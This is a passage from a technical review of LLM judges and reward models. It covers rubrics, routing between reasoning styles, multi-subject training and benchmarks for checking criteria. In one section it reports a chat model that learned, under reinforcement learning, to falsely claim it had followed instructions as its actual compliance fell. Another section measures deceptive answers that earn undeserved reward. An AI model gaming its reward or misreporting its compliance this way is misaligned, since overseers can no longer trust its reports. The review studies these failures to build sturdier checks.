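The step that added labels also had the judge start solving the reasoning problems itself. Chen and colleagues didn't separate the two effects by testing a judge that solved every problem first, with no labels, so the gain may come from solving the problems rather than from choosing when to solve them.

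The last step, supervised fine-tuning on rationales from stronger models, raised the Chat score by 3 points and lowered the Reasoning score by 1.1. Chen and colleagues think weaker models rarely discover good rubrics through reinforcement learning alone. Even a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got about 25% of its rationales wrong on the first attempt, mostly on harder chat tasks. o3 rewrote those after being shown the correct verdict.

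The labels can also misclassify questions of fact. In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The prompt classifies factual conversation as chat, so the judge wrote a rubric without making its own list of symptoms. A version without the SFT stage divided the weight among relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose a list that included "painful red or yellow skin lesions". The version with SFT gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other answer. Including accuracy in the rubric led the judge to consider the facts but not to check them. It objected to the skin lesions and also to "vision loss", although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

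An explicit label may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues also started from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and simply requested a verdict in a short prompt. At 32 billion parameters, this version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for the version with labels. It was much better at judging mathematics on RM-Bench (91.8% against 80.2%) and slightly worse at chat (74.2% against 75.3%). The starting models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

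### A habit learned in training

Given a new item, Mix-GRM starts writing in one of the two styles it learned in SFT, without any instruction about which method to use.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the style of the judge's rationale suited the task. They classified each rationale by structural signs, such as the number of principles and the presence of stock phrases. In their solve-first examples, the judge says it will "solve the instruction". A rationale matched its task if it used principles on a preference task or solved first on a correctness task. Rationales matched 73% of the time after SFT and 95% after RLVR.

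The researchers call this change spontaneous because the RLVR reward has no term for style. But every SFT example had paired a style with its intended kind of task, so the judge already strongly favored that pairing when reinforcement learning began.

Some of the rise may reflect a real advantage in accuracy. After SFT, each single-style judge beat the other on its intended tasks, so rationales in the style intended for the task would probably have earned the reward slightly more often. But reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's output less varied, so a style that is already common on one kind of task can become dominant there even if it is no more accurate.

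A fairer test would apply RLVR to a judge trained on randomly assigned styles. The Mix-GRM experiment had no such judge. At first, about half of the judge's rationales would match the task, using principles for subjective preference and verification for objective correctness. If RLVR then raised that share well above half, the judge would have learned the pairing from the reward alone.

A high match rate also doesn't guarantee that the judge is using the better method. RM-Bench's chat items are in the preference group, so a judge counts as matching when it uses principles on them. But these items test facts, and the depth judge was more accurate on them than the breadth judge. After RLVR, the mixed judge's accuracy was between theirs.

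### What the choice is worth

The scores of the single-style judges give an estimate of how much a good choice could add. Suppose a router sends each item to either the breadth judge or the depth judge, and picks the intended one with probability q. If the intended judge has accuracy m on that kind of task and the other has accuracy n, the expected accuracy is

q × m + (1 − q) × n

This assumes that the router's mistakes are no more common on hard items than on easy ones. On preference tasks after SFT, a router that is right 95% of the time would score

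0.95 × 69.3% + 0.05 × 65.9% ≈ 69.1%

compared with 65.9% for always using the depth judge. The table averages preference and correctness, with equal weight for each.

| Policy | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the breadth judge | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| Always use the depth judge | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| Choose by task type, right 95% of the time | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| Choose by task type, always right | 71.1% | 74.4% |
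| Mixed judge | 71.8% | 75.7% |

After SFT, choosing the style for each item with 95% accuracy scores about 1.1 points higher than using the better single style throughout. After RLVR, it brings no gain because the two judges are equally accurate on preference. Sending preference items to the breadth judge then doesn't help, and sending correctness items there by mistake lowers accuracy.

The mixed judge still scores higher than a router that always chose the right style would, by 0.7 and 1.3 points at the two stages. After SFT, its style matched the task only 73% of the time. A router with that accuracy would average 70.2%, 1.5 points below the mixed judge. If these leads aren't due to chance, training on both styles must add something besides the ability to choose between them.

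Unsuitable examples may have done lasting harm to the single-style judges. The breadth judge, for example, learned to assess mathematics by listing qualities, while the mixed judge never saw such rationales. Another possibility is that skills carry over, so that practice at solving problems helps a judge assess accuracy when it writes a list of principles. Researchers could investigate by supplying the first words of each rationale to force the mixed judge to use one style on every task. If its lists of principles then predicted preferences better than the breadth judge's lists, the mixed training must have improved the lists themselves.

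Choosing a judge for each subtask, rather than one for preference and one for correctness, might help more. Using the better of the two single-style judges after RLVR on each of the 18 subtasks would give 72.3% on preference and 77.9% on correctness, an average of 75.1%. That is 0.7 points better than always using the depth judge. This figure is optimistic because the winners are chosen after the scores are known, and some of them won by luck.

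Choosing separately for each item has the most potential. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a pair, exactly one of them is right. If their accuracies are a1 and a2 and they disagree on a share d of the items, a router that always picked the right judge would score

(a1 + a2 + d) / 2

If two judges are each 71% accurate and disagree on 20% of items, choosing the correct judge every time they disagree would give 81% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their judges disagree, so the highest accuracy they could reach together is unknown. To get near it, a router would have to predict which judge is right about each pair, and knowing the type of task would not be enough.

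### A router with a budget

*Reasoning Is Not Free*, by a different group also cited as Zhang and colleagues, introduces RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). For each item, RACER decides whether a Qwen3 judge should reason at length before its verdict. A developer could train a router in much the same way to choose between principles and verification.

The router is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers and outputs the probability that the judge should reason. To train it, the researchers had each judge assess about 40,000 pairs in both modes and recorded which verdicts were correct and how many tokens each mode used.

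Let z be a question with its two answers, l the label, and a the router's decision, which is 1 for reasoning and 0 for no reasoning. The reward r is 1 if the verdict in the chosen mode matches the label and 0 otherwise. The cost c is the number of tokens relative to the mode without reasoning. The router's policy, π, should

maximize E[r(z, a, l)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

where E is the average over the training data and C is the budget. A budget of 2 allows twice as many tokens, on average, as judging everything without reasoning.

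If judging an item with reasoning costs k times as much as judging it without, a router with an average budget of C times the non-reasoning cost can use reasoning on at most a share (C − 1) / (k − 1) of items. Because k varies between datasets, a router trained on one can overspend or underspend on another. On WildGuardMix, a set of safety questions, k is 3.4, so a budget of 2 allows reasoning on about 42% of items. A router that kept the same share on OffsetBias, where k is 4.7, would spend about 2.5 and exceed its budget. On Magpie Ultra, k is 11.2, so the router learns to use reasoning on about 10% of items. At that rate it would spend only 1.4 on OffsetBias and leave much of the budget unused.

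RACER prepares for such shifts by training for the worst case. It considers every reweighting of the training data within a fixed distance of the original, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The router must maximize its accuracy under the least favorable reweighting, and stay within budget under the most expensive one. The worst case for accuracy gives training example i a weight proportional to

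exp((average reward − reward on i) / τ)

where a smaller τ means more caution. With τ = 1, a pair that the judge gets wrong counts about 2.7 times as much as one it gets right. A similar formula gives more weight to expensive pairs.

On data like the training set, RACER matched or beat the accuracy of reasoning every time, with about half the compute. Increasing the budget soon stopped improving accuracy. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.7% when the budget went from 2 to 3, then stayed the same at 4.

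The researchers also tested RACER on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which were not used to train it. With a budget of 4, it beat the best of three earlier routers by 0.6 points for the smallest judge and 1.1 points for each of the two larger ones. It used slightly more budget than the best earlier router at two of the three sizes, which may explain a little of the lead.

When the researchers trained on WildGuardMix and tested on OffsetBias, the version that was cautious about overspending stayed within budget but was less accurate than the others. They switched this caution off for the tests on the three benchmarks. They advise choosing the kind of caution according to whether new questions are likely to be cheaper or more expensive, which a developer may not know.

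The researchers also tried a simpler method, which was to prompt the 4-billion-parameter judge, in its non-reasoning mode, to decide whether each pair needed reasoning. This failed because the judge selected reasoning for almost every pair, which used about as much compute as reasoning every time. Classifying the task type, as RM-R1's prompt requires, is easier because the type is often clear from the task's wording, while the need for reasoning depends on what the judge would get wrong without it.

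If a router like RACER chose between Mix-GRM's two styles, it could mostly ignore the budget, because the styles use similar numbers of tokens. It would only have to predict which style is more likely to be right. *Reasoning Is Not Free* found that larger Qwen3 models had less to gain from picking the better of their two modes. If the same pattern holds for Mix-GRM's styles, routing would help stronger judges less.

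### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

A router can also work without a trained network, by using the model's own uncertainty. E-GRM, the judge introduced in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first produces five quick answers with some randomness. If at least four agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

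Quick answers were enough for 58% of the competition problems in MATH. The researchers compared the full system with versions that lacked one or both of its main parts.

| Version | Accuracy | Time per question | Computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 2.2 s | 15.7 |
| Always reasons | 75.2% | 3.4 s | 23.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 2.2 s | 15.9 |
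| Neither part | 69.1% | 3.6 s | 23.7 |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning saved about a third of the time and computation. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which Xue and colleagues attribute to errors that creep in when a model reasons about simple problems. (They state larger savings elsewhere, 62% of the time and 49% of the computation, but these don't fit the measurements above.)

The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. Xue and colleagues report the same 78.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, and for a separate set of 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science. At least one of these is probably a copying error.

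These tests also measure how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges other models' answers. On the judging benchmarks, E-GRM is about as accurate as RM-R1 at each size. For instance, the 32-billion-parameter versions scored 79.2% and 79.1% on RM-Bench, and 91.5% and 91.4% on RewardBench. Xue and colleagues don't report how much time the method saves on those benchmarks.

Agreement is a weaker signal when a judge has only two verdicts to choose from. A judge guessing at random between A and B would give the same verdict in at least four of five attempts 37.5% of the time, so it would often appear certain. Five random guesses at a numerical answer would almost never agree.

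A consistent bias is a worse problem because uncertainty can show only that a judge's verdicts vary, not that they are consistently wrong. If a judge prefers the longer, wrong answer on 90% of its quick attempts, at least four out of five attempts will agree on that answer 92% of the time. The system would then skip reasoning on an item where checking might have corrected the verdict.

### Conflicts between subjects in training

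A single judge that learns several methods also has to learn several subjects, and progress in one subject can undo progress in another. *RM-OPD*, published in October 2026, measures this on RewardBench by training a judge with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on mathematics and programming, then on both plus safety.

| Subjects in training | Mathematics | Programming | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
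| None (starting model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and programming | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics, programming and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Each time the researchers added a subject to the training, accuracy fell in mathematics but rose in programming, so training on one subject can also help with another.

The proposed explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's parameters. Let Le be the model's error on subject e (the quantity that training reduces), ge its gradient, λe the weight of the subject in training, and η the size of one training step. The step changes the error by approximately

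ΔLe ≈ −η × [λe·‖ge‖² + the sum of λd·(ge · gd) over the other subjects d]

The first term in the brackets always reduces the error. The product ge · gd is positive when training on the two subjects moves the parameters in similar directions and negative when it moves them in opposing ones. If the negative products outweigh the rest, the step makes the judge worse at subject e. The drops in the table are consistent with this, although some of the decline could come from mathematics making up a smaller share of the training.

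The remedy is to make the choice during training, so that the finished judge needs no router. The researchers first train a separate specialist for each subject. A new model, the student, then writes its own judgments, and the specialist for that subject evaluates every token. The training signal for a token is

log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

so the student becomes more likely to write tokens that the specialist considers more probable than it does. This gives feedback on the whole rationale, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict.

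The specialists also see written criteria that the student doesn't. Under these criteria, the mathematics specialist should check derivations, the programming specialist should check whether code works, and the safety specialist should look for both harmful help and needless refusals. Adding the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, with the largest gain in safety, and lengthened the judgments from about 3,500 tokens to 4,400. Principles therefore helped even in subjects that call for verification, at least when they specified what to verify.

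Mathematics made up 63% of the tokens the student wrote, and safety 15%. Without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy was 3.4 points lower in programming and 2.5 points lower in safety, but barely changed in mathematics. Some of the apparent conflict between subjects may be due to one subject dominating the training.

When training started from a DeepSeek reasoning model, the student beat the jointly trained judge by 2.1 to 6.1 points on four benchmarks. It averaged 79.5% across 12 test sets, slightly more than the 79.1% from using the right specialist for each subject. As with Mix-GRM, one model that had learned from several sources did at least as well as always choosing the best of several separate models.

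Mix-GRM's two styles may reduce this kind of conflict, because different formats could help the model keep its behavior on different tasks separate. Neither study tests that idea. RM-OPD's training data contained no ordinary chat or creative writing, and its results on those tasks were mixed. The student scored 61.0% on a set of RM-Bench chat items, compared with 58.1% for the jointly trained judge, but 65.0% on RMB's creative writing pairs, compared with the judge's 67.7%.

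## Tasks that call for both correctness and taste

A router or a task label assigns one method to a whole task, but many tasks need both. A parent who asks how to treat a child's fever needs the right dose for the child's weight, which a judge can check against official guidance, and an explanation that a worried person can follow. Code has to work and be readable to other programmers. A research report needs accurate claims and a clear argument. Some open-ended requests include exact constraints, such as a request for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times.

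Zhang and colleagues say Mix-GRM is weak on tasks that call for both correctness and taste, such as research reports. They suspect that reinforcement learning tied each way of judging so closely to one kind of task that the judge became less flexible when a task needs both. They propose judges that blend the two, and benchmarks that test the trade-off between style and logic, but they haven't tried either.

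Another option is to choose a method for each criterion. RM-R1 labels a whole task, but a judge that works by criterion can count words with a program, look up a source, and give its own opinion on clarity, all for the same answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies this idea to code for web pages. Its judge examines the code to check whether the features work and screenshots to assess the colors and layout.

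### One report, five criteria

Suppose a city council asks for a report of at most 800 words, with at least five sources, on whether electric buses would save it money over ten years. Report A is well written but concludes that the buses would save money, although its own sources show a loss. Report B reaches the right conclusion but is dull and thin. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | How the judge checks it | Report A | Report B |
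|---|---|---|---|
| At most 800 words | A program counts them | 1 | 1 |
| At least five sources | A program counts them | 1 | 1 |
| The sources support the main conclusion | The judge looks them up | 0 | 1 |
| Depth of analysis | The judge's opinion | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Clarity for council members | The judge's opinion | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Looking up sources takes the most work. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes FACT, a procedure that pairs each statement in a report with the web page it cites and checks whether the page supports the statement. *CompareDR* (2026) limits this work by letting the judge request at most one outside check per criterion, and generally only if the result could change the score. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tells the judge to award a criterion only when it can cite evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive,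 the judge withholds the point and reports a fault in the rubric. These checks don't guarantee that a claim is true, because the source may be wrong.

Report A has the higher average because its style makes up for a false conclusion. This can also happen with real scoring schemes. *ViDR* (2026) averages five scores from 1 to 5, one of which measures whether evidence supports the main claims. A report with a 1 for evidence and 5s for everything else averages 4.2, more than a report with 4s throughout. *Thomson* (2026) averages factuality over all the claims in a report, so one unsupported claim in 50 lowers the score by only 2%, even if that claim is the main conclusion.

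A hard rule prevents this by ranking any report that fails on the main conclusion below any report that passes. Style then matters only when comparing two reports that both pass or both fail.

### Hard rules and graded principles

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) introduced ReVeR, a system of two 4-billion-parameter models. One reads the instruction and writes a rubric without seeing any answers. The other judges each answer separately. The rubric contains hard rules, which an answer must meet and which are scored 0 or 1, and principles, which an answer can satisfy to some degree and which are scored from 0 to 100. The judge can run up to three short Python programs per answer for tasks such as counting and arithmetic.

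An answer's score is

(hard rules passed) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so principles affect the ranking only among answers that pass the same number of hard rules. If the first three criteria for the bus reports are hard rules, report A scores 2 + 185/202 ≈ 2.92, and report B, the accurate one, ranks higher with 3 + 80/202 ≈ 3.40.

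However, the formula counts every hard rule equally. If report B ran to 810 words, its score would fall to 2.40 and the polished, false report would win. To prevent this, a developer would have to rank the main conclusion above the other hard rules. ReVeR's judge also can't search for sources, so it would have to assess the conclusion from the text alone.

The college question shows why programs are useful. Neither answer named a college. ReVeR's program counted 16 p's in one and 13 in the other, and the judge preferred the first, as the experts did. RubricARM had the same rule in its rubric but no tools. It chose the other answer in all six comparisons, and in one rationale it wrote that only that answer had enough p's.

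A rule about arithmetic can also settle a case that seems to depend on judgment. The RubricBench question about savings gave no interest rate, and the answer that assumed 3% miscalculated the total as about $337,000 instead of $291,000. ReVeR's rubric allowed the answer to state an assumption but required any calculation to be correct, so the answer failed a hard rule.

#### What the training and the tools contribute

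Liu and Wang tested ReVeR on 11 sets of items from existing benchmarks. One set is based on IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check, and another consists of ordinary chat.

| Judge | Average of 11 sets | IFEval pairs | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model, same procedure | 57.0% | 70.7% | 75.3% |
| ReVeR after SFT | 68.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| ReVeR after RL on the rubric writer | 69.1% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
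| RubricARM, 8B | 66.3% | 70.8% | 89.4% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 65.6% | 63.2% | 95.3% |

ReVeR leads on exact constraints but trails on chat. Liu and Wang don't report results for a version without tools, so we can't tell how much the programs contribute. TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge that also runs code, scored 83.0% on the IFEval pairs, which suggests that programs matter on that task. But the untrained model scored only 70.7% with the same tools, so a judge also has to learn how to use them.

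The principles were much less reliable than the hard rules. Across the benchmarks, about 41% of pairs tied on hard rules, and judging those pairs by the principles gave the right answer only 58% to 59% of the time. On the instruction-following items of RubricBench, ReVeR after SFT was right on 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules and 43.4% of those decided by principles. The comparison isn't fair, because RubricBench selects misleading pairs and the pairs that reach the principles are probably harder, but it does show that adding principles isn't enough to make a judge good at assessing taste.

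The RL stage rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric led to the right verdict. Average accuracy rose by 1 point, but the rubrics matched the experts' criteria less closely, with F1 on the same instruction-following items falling from 46.3% to 38.1%. Ties earned no reward, and a score out of 100 breaks ties more easily than a yes-or-no rule. The model therefore wrote more principles about general qualities such as accuracy and dropped specific requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

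The rubrics for a simple health question, "how to drink water", changed in a similar way. The SFT version matched three of five expert criteria, and the RL version matched only the one about safety. Neither version had a criterion for treating the question as one about healthy drinking habits, which was how the experts read it.

#### A model that learned to praise itself

Liu and Wang also used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with reinforcement learning. With RubricARM as the judge, the model learned to claim that it had followed its instructions, and did so explicitly in 56 of 541 IFEval responses, compared with 1 before training. The share of responses that met every constraint fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that uses an LLM judge, rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but most of that gain disappeared when the benchmark adjusted for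 style.

Models trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims, and 76.0% of their responses met every constraint. A claim of compliance can sway a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a check that counts the words.

### Checkable and fuzzy criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule to train a model that answers questions about images. They classify each criterion as essential or additional, and as checkable or fuzzy.

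For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't receive the correct value, because it might copy that rather than extract what the answer says. For a fuzzy criterion, a judge compares the answer with a written reference and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the image, so neither can work out the correct answer and credit a response that didn't give it.

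The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more get only partial credit. If the main conclusion of the bus report is an essential criterion, report A gets a reward of zero. If the word limit is only an additional criterion, report B keeps most of its score even at 810 words.

On three training sets, this method raised the model's average over 15 tests to 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%. Ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer, reached 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the zeroing rule contributes.

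To test the checking on its own, Yu and colleagues wrote several kinds of faulty answers and measured how often the reward model gave them undeserved credit.

| Version | Accuracy on normal answers | Credit for no final answer | Credit for plausible wrong answers | Credit for answers written to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
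| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

The versions are about equally accurate on normal answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show the benefit of the program. The benefit matters in training, where a model can learn to repeat any trick that earns a reward. The full system is still far from secure, since deceptive answers received undeserved credit 18% of the time.

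### Factual and process criteria

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 writes a reference solution to each question, then a rubric that separates facts from reasoning. The factual criteria cover the intermediate and final results, and the process criteria cover the necessary steps and the logic.

An answer that passes every factual criterion gets the full reward of 1, whatever its reasoning. Any other answer gets the total weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If a rubric has one factual criterion with a weight of 5 and two process criteria with weights of 3 and 2, an answer that fails the factual criterion but passes both process criteria gets 0.5.

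This suits science questions because it doesn't penalize an unusual route to the right answer. It would work badly for the council's report, since any report with the right facts would get full marks, however hard it was to read.

The process criteria added little. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% when rewarded for the final answer alone, 53.5% when trained with factual criteria alone, and 53.7% with both kinds. In the full method, the model also revises its best attempt based on the criteria it failed, and it averaged 55.2% with factual criteria alone and 55.8% with both. The small difference makes sense because process criteria affect the reward only when an answer has failed a factual criterion.

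### How reliably judges check single criteria

All three systems need a judge that can tell whether an answer meets a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which measures how well LLM judges do this. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work, and the judge answers yes or no. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. Two groups of people labeled every item independently, agreed on 90.4%, and rechecked the rest.

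The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output doesn't meet, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

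The best models of spring 2026 were about as accurate as the annotators, and newer models are probably better. But these scores apply only to clear criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed any that required subjective preference. In the research half, the judge sees only the question and the report. It checks whether the report contains a required fact or argument, but not whether the report's other claims are true.

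Judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one case, a rule required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved English because the user had written in English. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related mistake, in which a judge passes a criterion with two requirements after checking only one.

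The three leading proprietary models' errors overlapped little, averaging 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. A second opinion from a different model could therefore catch many errors.

#### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested three common adjustments on a fifth of the items, using six models. The first was to change the prompt's wording. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, strict and flexible prompts changed scores by at most 4 points.

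The second adjustment was to check several criteria in one request. Sending an average report once for each of 26 criteria takes about 185,000 input tokens, compared with about 50,000 when the criteria are checked in batches of four. On research reports, batches of four changed scores by less than 2 points. On coding, they lowered every model's score, and Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 lost 23 to 31 points. The relevant evidence in a coding record is scattered over many actions, so the judge has to search a long text for several things at once.

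The third was a majority vote over repeated checks by the same judge. On research reports, it rarely added more than 1 point. On coding, five votes added 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.0 for Kimi K2.6, and further votes helped little. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and voting made those errors more consistent.

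The coding figures in these tests are rough. The subset has about 170 coding items, and in the full coding set the agent failed to meet only about 17% of the criteria. If the subset is similar, its smallest category has about three failed criteria, and a different verdict on one of them would change a model's overall score by about 4 points. Changes of a few points may therefore be chance, but the large losses from batching are too consistent to dismiss that way.

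### Errors in the criteria and their checks

An LLM judge can use hard rules to verify which answers are acceptable, then use principles to rank those answers. In this setup, a mistake in a hard rule does much more harm than a mistake in a principle.

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research requests that the LongCat report describes, has 2,593 expert criteria for 101 requests, or about 26 each. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 right for 26% of reports. When the score is an average across criteria, one wrong judgment usually changes it slightly. But if failing any essential criterion reduces the reward to zero, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria would give no reward to 23% of good reports with five essential criteria, and to 40% of those with ten. Developers should therefore keep the number of essential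 criteria small and use the separate requests and second opinions for those.

Better checking can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Before the RL stage, ReVeR's rubrics covered 31% of the experts' criteria for chat questions and 47% for instruction following. The two other rubric writers that Liu and Wang tested covered even less. If the rubric for the bus report omitted the main conclusion, report A would outscore report B by 2.92 to 2.40 under ReVeR's formula, even if the judge checked every other criterion perfectly.
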